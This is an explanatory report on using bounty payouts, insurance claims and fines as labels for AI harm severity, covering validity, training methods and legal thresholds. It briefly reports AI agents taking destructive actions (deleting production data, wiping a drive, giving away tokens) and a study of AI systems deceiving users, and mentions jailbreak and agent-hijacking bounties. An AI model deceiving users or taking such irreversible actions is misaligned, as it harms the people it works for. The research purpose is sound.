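# Market prices as training labels for harm severity in AI systems

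## What does it mean to measure harm by its price?

A price label is a sum of money used to record a harm's severity, meaning how bad the harm is if it happens. Many existing records could supply such labels. Companies pay researchers who report flaws in their software, insurers pay claims, and regulators impose fines, and each of these payments links a dollar figure to a description of something that went wrong or could have. People who build and run AI systems could use these figures in training, to teach a system which harms are worse, or in risk triage, which means deciding which reports, incidents or requests to deal with first. Whether the figures are good enough for these uses depends mostly on who paid and for what.

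For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched X for posts in which people shared evidence of AI systems deceiving their users or acting against instructions. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports, and a stronger one found clear evidence in 895 of them. Merging duplicates left 698 separate incidents.

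Only one of the following incidents has a recorded dollar figure. An AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury received a request for 4 SOL, a small sum in another currency, and sent the stranger 5.2% of the total supply of its own token, worth about $270,000. The coding agent Claude Code deleted an entire production infrastructure, including 2.5 years of student submissions. Google's Antigravity wiped a drive that held years of photographs and client work. A coding tool inside Amazon's cloud business caused a 13-hour outage. A lawsuit alleges a link between conversations with an OpenAI chatbot and a murder-suicide. Ranking these incidents by recorded dollars would put the token transfer above the deaths and treat the deaths as no more severe than the lost photographs.

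Shaffer Shane and colleagues had the language model score harm from 0 to 6 rather than in dollars. The scores depend largely on the response the harm called for: routine corrective work scores a 2, an intervention beyond standard procedures a 3, and global, irrecoverable consequences a 6. They treat the scores as a guide to what to investigate first, not as an absolute measure of severity. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes human review of incident reports as increasingly impractical at such volumes, so a ready-made severity figure is appealing.

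### Severity, risk and labels

*AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, defines severity as the magnitude or intensity of the negative impacts that follow from an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unintended consequences. Probability is how likely the harm is. Risk combines severity and probability, in the simplest case by multiplying them. A 1% chance of losing $1 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $10,000, although the $1 million loss is a hundred times as severe.

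In machine learning, a model learns from examples, and a label is the recorded answer for an example, such as "cat" for a photograph or "severity 4" for an incident report. Training adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels, so the model reproduces whatever the labels measure, including any errors. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one we care about.

A reward model is a proxy too. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes it as a component that evaluates a system's output and produces a reward signal. Usually, people compare two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one. The reward model learns from many such choices to score answers, and training then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. A price label could replace the human choice. The chatbot would not be trained on the price directly, but an error in the price would still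 affect it through the reward model.

### Who pays whom, and when

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a flaw to the organisation responsible for it. The organisation usually pays before the flaw has hurt anyone, so the sum relates to a harm that might have happened. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems in March. It covers cases such as an attacker's text hijacking a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. For other misbehaviour by agents, the reporter must show "plausible and material harm". SecurityWeek gives the top payment as $7,500, with the amount at OpenAI's discretion. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) that only produces rude language is out of scope and earns nothing.

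An insurance customer pays a premium in advance for cover. After a loss, the customer makes a claim, and the insurer pays it up to the policy limit. The premium reflects risk, because the insurer has to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be, while the claim payment relates to a harm that has already happened.

A company that breaks a rule pays a fine to the state after a regulator or court finds against it. In a settlement, the accused party pays the claimant to end a dispute, generally before a court has ruled. Stolen funds are different because nobody agrees to the price. The thief takes what is there, and the record gives its market value.

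These figures are useful because somebody had money at stake in getting them right. An insurer that misjudges losses year after year goes out of business, while an annotator who rates a data breach 4 when it deserved a 3 loses nothing. But payers only have an incentive to be right about their own loss, which may be a small part of the harm.

The price figures also already exist, whereas human ratings have to be collected. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, note that the high cost of human preference data may limit its use, and Wu calls human feedback resource-intensive. Human ratings are also imperfect. In a study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, two expert reviewers scored 52 posts for evidence of scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing goals of its own). Their agreement was 0.70 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give,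 but this test did not cover the harm scores. The MIT tracker uses a language model to rate severity, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges that the project has not yet completed a systematic validation study.

A third advantage of using prices is that money puts different kinds of harm on one scale. This seems to be the weakest of the advantages, and the severity scales that experts already use provide evidence for caution.

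NIST, the US standards agency, publishes slides on AI incident management that include a five-level scale, and its third level puts 1 to 99 deaths beside financial losses of $1 million to $100 million. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a closely matching scale. Its fourth level puts losses of $100 million to $10 billion beside the loss of up to 1 million lives and the breakdown of democratic institutions. Dividing losses by deaths gives about $1 million a death on the third level and $10,000 a death at the top of the fourth. The designers presumably meant the bands as rough anchors. But price labels act as an exchange rate even if no one intended one, because a model trained on dollar amounts will weigh a death against a lost database by whatever was paid in each case.

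### What goes into a price

A rough formula connects the price on record to the harm behind it:

P ≈ min(C, H × s × q × u)

H is the full harm to everyone affected, measured in money. This assumes that the harm has a money value. The、factor s is the share of H that falls on the payer, and q is the chance that somebody notices the harm and pursues it. The factor u covers influences unrelated to harm, and equals 1 when there are none. C is the cap, if there is one.

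Suppose a harm totals $10 million, the payer bears 30% of it, there is a 50% chance of pursuit, and the price is capped at $1 million. Multiplying the first three terms gives $1.5 million, which the cap reduces to $1 million. A $100 million harm on the same terms also has a price of $1 million. If the payer bears only 1% of that larger harm, its price falls to $500,000, half the price of the harm one-tenth its size.

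The token transfer shows why s matters. If 5.2% of the supply was worth $270,000 before the transfer, the whole supply was worth about $5.2 million. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the token's price then crashed by 60%, so the holders of the remaining supply would have lost nearly $3 million on paper, which the recorded figure omits.

The chance of pursuit, q, affects different kinds of price differently. Parties who settle before trial discount the sum for the possibility that the claimant would lose, so q lowers each price. With insurance claims, a loss that nobody reports has no price, so q shows up as missing records. In that case, the cap applies to each payment first, and q then lowers the average. Visibility also affects which incidents reach a database. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that collections built from news stories favour events with significant, measurable harm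 and miss technical ones.

Caps include insurance policy limits and the highest reward a bounty offers. A harm outside a bounty's scope effectively has a cap of zero.

As for u, bounties changed a good deal in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with harm. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that Google cut its standard rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser because AI tools make it easy to produce detailed but low-value reports. Serious flaws in the data-transfer tool curl were no less serious after January, but the project suspended its paid bounty that month because of what its creator called an "explosion in AI slop reports", according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

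Other price changes are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 in April for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five questions in a biological safety test. In July OpenAI (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak of the same model to $50,000. The company may have come to see the danger as greater, or it may have wanted more people to try. A system trained on both figures would have two values for the same kind of flaw. Some price differences probably do track harm. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data through a flagship AI product and up to $15,000 for a similar attack on a standard one. Flagship products presumably have more users who could be harmed.

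Blame and ability to pay also belong in u. A regulator may fine a reckless company more than a careful one whose product did the same damage, and a claimant cannot collect more than a bankrupt defendant has.

### Noise, systematic error and validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain measurement error with the example of a person's height. Each ruler reading equals the true height plus an error. If the errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they cancel, and the average of many readings approaches the true height. If the errors are also independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so the average of a hundred readings is ten times as precise as a single reading.

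Self-reported heights on dating websites contain systematic error. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study by Toma and colleagues, who found that both men and women overstate their height, and that men do so more often and by a larger amount. Averaging a million profiles would give a very precise figure that is still too high, because more data of the same kind does not remove systematic error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links random error to a measure's reliability and systematic error to its validity.

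An incident usually has only one price, so any averaging has to happen across similar incidents, as a model learns what a typical breach or outage costs. Below the cap, logarithms separate the harm from the error:

log P ≈ log H + log(s × q × u)

If the second term varies at random around the same average for every kind of harm, the variation mostly averages out in a large dataset. The prices may all be too low by some common factor, but the kinds of harm are still ranked correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the average differs between kinds. If payers bear most of the cost of stolen funds and hardly any of the cost of a privacy breach, more records make the model more confident in the wrong ranking. The cap also hides differences in severity, because under a $1 million limit, a loss of $2 million and a loss of $200 million both produce a $1 million payment.

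Severity is what Jacobs and Wallach call a construct, an abstraction that people can't observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that construct validity has received limited attention in the evaluation of AI systems.

If a measure is unreliable, its validity is doubtful too. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that inferred teaching quality from test results. Prices can be highly reliable and still not be valid measures of harm. A published reward table gives the same sum for the same category of flaw every time, but it may put the categories in the wrong order of severity.

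Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Face validity requires only that a measure seem plausible, and prices mostly do. Content validity is stricter, because the measure must cover the whole construct and nothing else. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data on 1,498 incidents with ratings for ten kinds of harm. Financial loss is one of them, and others include physical injury, privacy, civil rights and damage to democracy. Each kind has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so each incident has 30 severity figures, compared with one for a price label.

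Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, such as expert ratings of severity. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement means little if the other measure is unsound. For example, two scores of criminal risk that both treat arrests as crimes will agree, but both will miss crimes that led to no arrest. Insurance claims and bounties could likewise agree if both leave out harm to people outside the transaction. Discriminant validity fails when a measure tracks some other construct, as when a settlement depends on the defendant's wealth.

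Two further aspects of validity concern usefulness. For predictive validity, prices should relate to relevant facts that were not used to set them, such as how long victims took to recover. For hypothesis validity, prices should support claims about severity that we have good reason to believe, such as that leaking medical records is worse than leaking the same number of email addresses.

Consequential validity, the last of the seven, concerns the effects of acting on a measure. Judging teachers by test scores encouraged them to teach to the test. Programmes that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for need underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had had less access to care. Triage by price label would give people a reason to attach a dollar figure to anything they wanted someone to read, and would leave people without a figure waiting.

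## How does a sum of money become a training target or a triage rank?

Suppose a developer has four records, each pairing a description of a harm with a price: a $500 bounty for a minor flaw, a $20,000 bounty for a serious one, a $2 million claim payment and a $1 billion fine. The developer could train a model to predict the prices, or only to rank them. The developer could also use predicted losses to reduce the reward an AI system earns in training, or to help people decide which cases to review. These methods use different parts of the information in a price and can lead to opposite decisions from the same records.

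### Predicting the price

The most direct method is regression. A model reads a description x and outputs a number f(x), and training brings that number as close as possible to the recorded price P. The usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error over the n records:

error = (1/n) × Σ (f(x_i) − P_i)²

Squaring gives large errors far more weight than small ones. If the model is 10% off on all four prices, it misses by $50, $2,000, $200,000 and $100 million. After squaring, the miss on the fine makes up more than 99.999% of the total. Valuing the $2 million claim payment at zero would add no more to the error than being 0.2% off on the fine. A model trained on raw dollars would therefore learn about the fine and almost nothing about bounties.

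Regression on the logarithm replaces each P with log10 P. The four targets become 2.7, 4.3, 6.3 and 9, so the fine is 6.3 units above the smallest bounty. Predicting $5,000 for the $500 bounty is now as bad as predicting $100 million for the $1 billion fine, because both are wrong by a factor of ten. Measuring error by ratio seems better for judging severity than measuring it in raw dollars, since a model that can't distinguish a minor flaw from a serious one is no use for sorting bug reports.

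A harm that nobody paid for has a price of zero, which has no logarithm. The developer can drop such records or add $1 to every price before taking logarithms. Adding $1 puts every unpaid harm 2.7 units below the $500 bounty, however severe the harm was.

Training on logarithms also makes the model underestimate average cost. The best single prediction for all four records would be their mean, about $250.5 million, on raw dollars, but their geometric mean, about $376,000, on logarithms. The same thing happens within a single kind of incident. If half of all breaches cost $1,000 and half cost $1 million, a log regression predicts about $32,000, although the average breach costs $500,500. The lower figure is reasonable as a typical severity, but a budget for a thousand breaches based on it would be far too small.

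When the logarithms follow a bell curve, a standard correction is to multiply the prediction by e^(v/2), where v is the variance of the errors in natural logarithms. The multiplier is about 7 for a standard deviation of 2 and about 90 for a standard deviation of 3, so a modest mistake in estimating the spread can make the estimated average loss far too high or too low.

### Ranking by price

A developer who trusts the order of the prices but not their size can train on pairs. The model gives each record a score s, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that one harm is worse than the other:

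P(i worse than j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley–Terry model, which Zhong and colleagues describe as well suited to comparisons between two items, converts the gap between two harms' scores into the probability that the higher-scoring harm is worse. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The recorded prices determine which harm in each pair counts as worse, and training raises the probability of that ordering by minimising −log σ(s_i − s_j), where s_i is the score of the worse harm and s_j is the score of the other.

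The four records make six pairs. All six comparisons would have had the same results if the fine had been $3 million instead of $1 billion, because the method uses only the order of the prices. It assumes that a higher price always means a worse harm, but assumes nothing about how much worse. Distortions in the prices therefore don't change the comparisons if the order stays the same.

The gap between two scores reflects how consistently one type of incident costs more than the other, not how much more it costs. If breaches cost more than outages in 73% of pairs, the gap tends towards 1, whether the typical difference is $10 or $10 million. If breaches cost more in every pair, no finite gap fits best, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until the developer stops it or adds a penalty for large scores. Losses that hit the same policy limit are tied, so they give the model no order to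 learn.

Developers who doubt that bounties and fines belong on one scale could compare bounties only with bounties and fines only with fines. In the example, this leaves one pair out of six. A larger dataset would supply more pairs of each type, but no direct evidence of how a bounty compares with a fine.

Pairwise training requires few new methods, since reward models commonly learn from pairs already. But those pairs usually contain two answers to the same request, while prices are attached to incidents that happened or might have happened. Before prices can guide a chatbot's answers, developers need a way to predict which incidents a given answer would make more likely.

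### Subtracting predicted harm from the reward

With such a prediction available, the developer can put the cost of harm directly into the reward:

reward = usefulness − λ × predicted harm cost

The constant λ is an exchange rate between dollars of harm and points of usefulness. Suppose an action earns 8 points for usefulness and λ is 1 point per $10,000. A predicted cost of $500 leaves 7.95 points, a cost of $20,000 leaves 6, and a cost of $2 million leaves −192. If doing nothing earns zero, the system learns to avoid the action once the predicted cost passes $80,000. The developer has to decide how many points to deduct per dollar of harm, because no market sets that rate.

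The costs should be in dollars here, even if the model learned them as logarithms. With a penalty of 1 point per log10 unit, two separate losses of $20,000 would add up to a penalty of 8.6 points, more than the 6.3 points for a single loss of $2 million. Scores from pairwise training can't be used here either, because they can't be converted back to dollars.

Developers already train systems with money in the reward, although the money can be something other than harm. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, trained a model to answer questions itself or pass them to any of 12 other models with different prices. Its reward was:

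reward = success × (K − λ × cost)

Success is 1 or 0, K is a fixed bonus, and the cost is the total spent on calls to other models. The reward is zero for a wrong answer, and higher for a right answer that costs less. Qian and colleagues trained three versions with different values of λ to study the trade-off.

If the cost of harm replaced the bill, the formula would rely on a forecast that can be wrong. The bill, by contrast, is calculated by counting the text processed and multiplying by a listed price. The formula also ignores cost whenever the task fails, so an agent that failed and deleted a customer's database would receive the same zero reward as one that failed and touched nothing. A harm penalty therefore has to apply to failures as well. Qian and colleagues also allow an optional cap for scaling costs, so that rewards stay comparable. If that cap cut off large harm costs, it would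 have the same effect as a policy limit.

Another option is to set a limit on harm instead of an exchange rate. The system maximises expected usefulness while keeping the expected harm cost at or below a budget d. During training, λ, the weight on harm, rises while the average cost is above the budget and falls while it is below. Safe RLHF, published by researchers at Peking University in 2023, uses a similar method, but its cost model learns from people's judgements of which answers are harmful, not from prices.

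When harm is measured in prices, the budget is a sum of money. A budget of $100 per task allows a $500 loss in every fifth task, a $2 million loss in one task out of 20,000, or a $1 billion loss in one task out of 10 million. All three patterns are equally acceptable under this limit because it constrains only the average loss.

### Deciding what to review

Triage doesn't need to change the AI system at all. Someone estimates the probability and the size of each possible loss, then acts if:

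probability × loss > cost of acting

Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) sets out the general rule for machine learning, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, even if the outcome it guards against is unlikely. Consider a report with a 1% chance of leading to a $2 million loss and another with a 60% chance of leading to a $20,000 loss. Their expected losses are $20,000 and $12,000, so the first report ranks higher. If a review costs $500, the rule justifies reviewing the larger loss at any probability above 0.025% and the smaller one at any probability above 2.5%.

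This ranking is fragile. If the true probability of the $2 million loss is 0.5%, its expected loss falls to $10,000 and the order reverses. Few reviewers could defend choosing 1% over 0.5%. Multiplying each probability by the logarithm of the price would also reverse the order, giving scores of 0.06 for the larger loss and 2.6 for the smaller. Adding the logarithm of the probability to the logarithm of the price gives the right order.

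The rule above also assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If a review would prevent 10% of the larger loss and 90% of the smaller one, it saves $2,000 in the first case and $10,800 in the second. It is better to compare the cost of a review with the expected loss it avoids.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, apply this version of the rule to AI agents. Their method reads the log of what an agent has done so far and scores each action on five features, including how irreversible it is and how much it could affect. Irreversibility multiplies the other four, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The scores, the customer's assets and the terms of an insurance contract then produce an expected claimable loss:

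expected claimable loss = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a claim and S is the size of the loss. D is the deductible, which the customer pays before the insurer pays anything, and C is the policy limit. The customer bears a further share ρ, and v reduces the figure when the log is weak evidence that the agent caused the loss. The rule calls for an intervention, such as a review, when the expected claim it avoids is at least as large as its extra cost.

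A 1% chance of a $2 million loss under a $1 million policy limit, with no other deductions, has an expected claimable loss of $10,000. The limit alone moves this case below the 60% chance of losing $20,000, which has an expected loss of $12,000.

On 1,000 real logs from coding agents, the rule cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI models achieved the same reduction but sent 51.3% of cases to reviewers, compared with 18.8% for the rule. Xu and colleagues assigned the losses by written rules, with 31 public cases to set the dollar scale, because closed insurance claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist. An expert audit accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which Xu and colleagues take as support for the labels but not for the size of the sums.

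The probabilities are also uncertain. On 5,000 coding logs, the action scores separated failures from successes with an accuracy of 0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more complex model that read the raw sequence of actions reached only 0.676.

### Where prices are in use

Prices seem to have a larger role in testing and deciding than in training. Zhong and colleagues describe two sources of preference labels for reward models, people and language models. One method they cover took helpfulness labels from people and harmlessness labels from a language model. Other reward models learn to judge whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct. None of these reward models uses payouts, claims or fines as labels.

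Dollar figures for harm appear mainly in benchmarks that score hacking agents by the money at stake, in work on underwriting AI risks, and in triage rules like the one by Xu and colleagues. Lawmakers and AI companies also use them much more simply, as cut-offs between catastrophic risks and the rest.

### Dollar cut-offs in law and company policy

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Large developers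 must publish their plans for managing these risks, and a developer that discovers such harm must report it to the state within 15 days.

None of the four prices in the worked example would qualify. The fine comes closest, but the law counts property damage, not penalties, and requires more than $1 billion of it. A cut-off also ignores how far a loss is above or below it, so it treats losses of $2 billion and $2 trillion the same, as it does losses of $900 and $900 million.

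Dividing $1 billion by 50 people implies a rate of $20 million a person, with a serious injury counting as much as a death. The bill's history is a good reason not to read this rate as a valuation. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the figures as $1 billion and 100 people, or $10 million a person. By September 2025, another Assembly analysis gave them as $1 billion and 50 people. The implied rate had doubled only because legislators lowered the casualty threshold.

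New York made the same change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, as covering harm to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of damage. The amended text, New York State Senate *S. 8828*, uses California's figures. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act also does not count a fall in the value of equity as property damage, so an AI incident that reduced the value of a company's shares by $5 billion and caused no other damage would not reach the dollar threshold.

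Neither state's figure appears to be an estimate of the value of a statistical life, which economists use to weigh the costs of safety rules. Under both laws, meeting either condition is enough, so nobody has to decide how much money equals a death. A model trained on the resulting categories would still learn to put 51 deaths and $1.1 billion of property damage in the same class.

Companies have partly copied these laws. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) focused on cases where weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) adopted California's definition. The risk-management part of the 2026 version, which took effect in June, has no dollar cut-off and commits the company to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each risk.

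OpenAI has two thresholds in force. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties and covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If those ranges start at 2,000 people and $200 billion, the implied rate is $100 million a person.

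| Law or framework | People | Money | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier draft | more than 100 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, as enacted | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, original | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | at least $1 billion | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, amended | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
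| xAI, August 2025 | more than 100 killed | more than $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI, legal duties | more than 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | about $100 million |

A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property and hurt nobody would be well above the legal threshold but far below OpenAI's own bar for severe harm. OpenAI still uses the higher bar. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also cover many lesser harms.

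Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risk without a dollar figure. It uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves thresholds like California's to separate compliance documents. For new chemical and biological weapons, the standard is whether their consequences could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. This avoids an exchange rate between lives and dollars, but people applying the policy still have to judge whether a different kind of disaster would be as bad as the pandemic.

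## Do bug bounty payouts track how serious a flaw is?

Bounties are easy to collect as price labels because many companies publish what they pay. But the published figure is usually a maximum, and the final sum depends on several judgements people make after a report arrives.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google sets its rewards. All six authors are affiliated with Google. Each of Google's programmes publishes a table of maximum rewards. The reward depends on the type of flaw, such as one that lets an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and on the product's tier, where Tier 0 means global impact. Google's engineers grade the quality of each report and the severity of the flaw. Most reports contain nothing for a product team to fix. For the rest, reviewers start from the table and adjust, for example paying less if the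 attack works only under narrow conditions.

Some adjustments are unrelated to the flaw. Google's *Bonus Awards Rules* describes extra payments for reports about chosen products during set periods. A 50% bonus raises the reward for a $1,000 flaw to $1,500 until the period ends.

Other programmes leave more to negotiation. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) reports that on Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software, the vendor and the researcher agree on a severity score during triage. The two sides often disagree. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) surveyed and interviewed bug hunters and found that their biggest problems were with the staff who grade reports and decide payouts, including slow replies and disputes over grades.

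### Do bounties agree with CVSS?

The usual alternative to a price is a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. The basic score depends on eight questions (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*). Four concern how easy the attack is, such as whether it works over a network and whether a victim has to do something first. Three concern damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. The last, called scope, is whether the attack reaches beyond the flawed component into something under separate security control.

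Each answer has a fixed weight. For attacks that stay within the component's scope, version 3.1 combines the weights like this, rounding up to one decimal place and stopping at 10:

score = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)) + 8.22 × V × K × P × U

C, I and A are the weights for the three kinds of damage, and V, K, P and U are the weights for ease of attack. Suppose anyone on the internet can read all of a server's data but can't change it. C is then 0.56, while I and A are zero. The damage part is 3.6 and the ease part is 3.9, for a score of 7.5, which counts as high. If a victim has to click a link first, U falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 6.5, which is medium.

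More than half of the 7.5 comes from ease of attack, which mostly affects how likely the harm is. CVSS scores therefore partly measure risk, although FIRST, the organisation that maintains the system, says they measure only severity. The basic score also does not account for who uses the software. Wunder and colleagues cite earlier criticism that CVSS leaves out consequences for human life, such as when a flaw is in a medical device.

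*Vulnerability Severity Scoring and Bounties* (Munaiah and Meneely, 2016) compared CVSS scores with the bounties for 703 flaws in 24 products. It found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.34, where 1 means that both measures put the flaws in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. If scores and bounties followed a joint bell curve, the flaw with the higher score would also have the larger bounty in about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A related analysis, *On the Disconnect between CVSS Scores and Vulnerability Bounties*, covered 851 flaws in 28 products and found a correlation of 0.28, or about 59% of pairs under the same assumption. The two datasets probably overlap, so the second result adds little independent support.

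Bug bounty payouts may differ from CVSS scores because companies pay for something other than severity, or because CVSS measures severity poorly and the companies know better. A survey of 196 CVSS users by Wunder and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation. Respondents disagreed about the scope of common flaws, whether an attack needed a victim's help, and where an attacker had to be. When 59 of them scored the same flaws again nine months later, 68% changed at least some of their severity ratings.

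The 68% figure makes the ratings look less consistent than they were, because it counts anyone who changed at least one rating. Wunder and colleagues planned for each person to score four flaws, so if changes were independent, a 25% chance of changing each rating would produce that figure. They also picked flaws and questions that experienced users had found troublesome, so disagreement on ordinary flaws may be lower.

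Inconsistent scoring can't account for most of the gap between CVSS and bounties. Random error weakens a correlation roughly in this way:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of CVSS × reliability of bounties)

Even if half of the variation in CVSS scores were noise and bounties had none, an observed correlation of 0.34 would imply a true correlation of only about 0.48. Pooling products may be another reason the correlation is low. A rich company may pay more for a minor flaw than a small company pays for a critical one, which weakens the overall correlation even if each company pays more for its own more serious flaws.

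Bounty programmes and CVSS also use different criteria. The related analysis found that 22 of the 34 criteria in bounty guidelines do not appear explicitly in the CVSS specification. Munaiah and Meneely report that bounty criteria refer more explicitly to running code and gaining extra privileges. They also note that the software's maintainers judge the bounty, whereas it is often unclear who assigned a CVSS score. Maintainers should know more than an outside scorer about what a flaw could do to their product, but they also have a budget to protect.

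Neither study compared bounties with actual losses, so the low correlation doesn't show which measure is better, only that they can't both be very good. If the two were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, each would correlate with true severity at only about 0.58. A developer who checked bounty labels against CVSS would learn little about the labels' accuracy, whether or not the two agreed.

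### What the money is for

A bounty is a wage as well as a valuation of the flaw, because the company has to pay enough to get skilled people to spend time on its products.

In July 2024, Google roughly tripled its top rewards in one of its main programmes. The maximum for a Tier 0 flaw rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while Tier 3 rewards stayed the same. Rewards had barely changed since 2013, while US consumer prices had risen by about a third. Wang and colleagues compared flaws reported before and after the increase, using 957 reported by 487 people between January 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, they used 367 flaws from two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed.

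The average payment for flaws that Google's reviewers graded high or critical rose from $2,291.80 to $7,558.48. Some of this rise may reflect a shift towards better-paid tiers, which Google grades separately from severity, but most of it presumably came from the new table. If a model were trained on records from both periods, its price labels for flaws with the same severity grade would be 3.3 times as high, on average, in the second period. On the log10 scale this is a gap of about 0.5, nearly a third of the gap between a $500 bounty and a $20,000 one.

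The increase attracted more of the flaws that Google wanted. Tier 0 reports rose by three a month, with no similar rise in the comparison programmes. Total reports rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, but in a test for a sudden jump in July 2024, only the rise in Tier 0 reports was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues still advise caution about cause and effect, because something outside Google could have changed at the same time.

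They also calculated the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward:

| Type of flaw | Found per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded high or critical | 9.88 and 15.33 | $2,291.80 and $7,558.48 | 0.24 |
| In a report of exceptional quality | 1.50 and 4.67 | $5,063.82 and $13,016.69 | 1.34 |

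Elasticity matters for price labels because it affects what a sensible buyer pays. Suppose learning about a flaw is worth V to the company, and the number of reports grows with the reward R at a constant elasticity η. In the textbook model of a single buyer, the company gets the most for its money when:

R = V × η / (1 + η)

If two kinds of flaw are each worth $10,000 to the company, the best reward is about $1,900 for the kind with an elasticity of 0.24 and about $5,700 for the kind with an elasticity of 1.34. The second reward is about three times as large only because researchers looking for that kind of flaw respond more to money. Google may not set rewards this way, and the elasticity estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 5.39 for exceptional reports. Still, any company that considers supply when setting rewards will pay different amounts for flaws of equal value. A flaw's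 value to the company may also be much less than the harm to its users.

Money is only part of what attracts researchers. Akgul and colleagues asked 56 people to list what mattered to them in bounty hunting, then asked 159 people in another survey to rate the resulting 54 factors. They converted the ratings into comparisons and fitted a form of the Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank harms by price. Rewards and the chance to learn ranked as the most important benefits, and reputation as one of the least important. Scope, meaning which products and flaws a programme accepts, was the factor that most distinguished one programme from another. A programme with a narrow scope or slow staff may therefore have to pay more for equally serious flaws.

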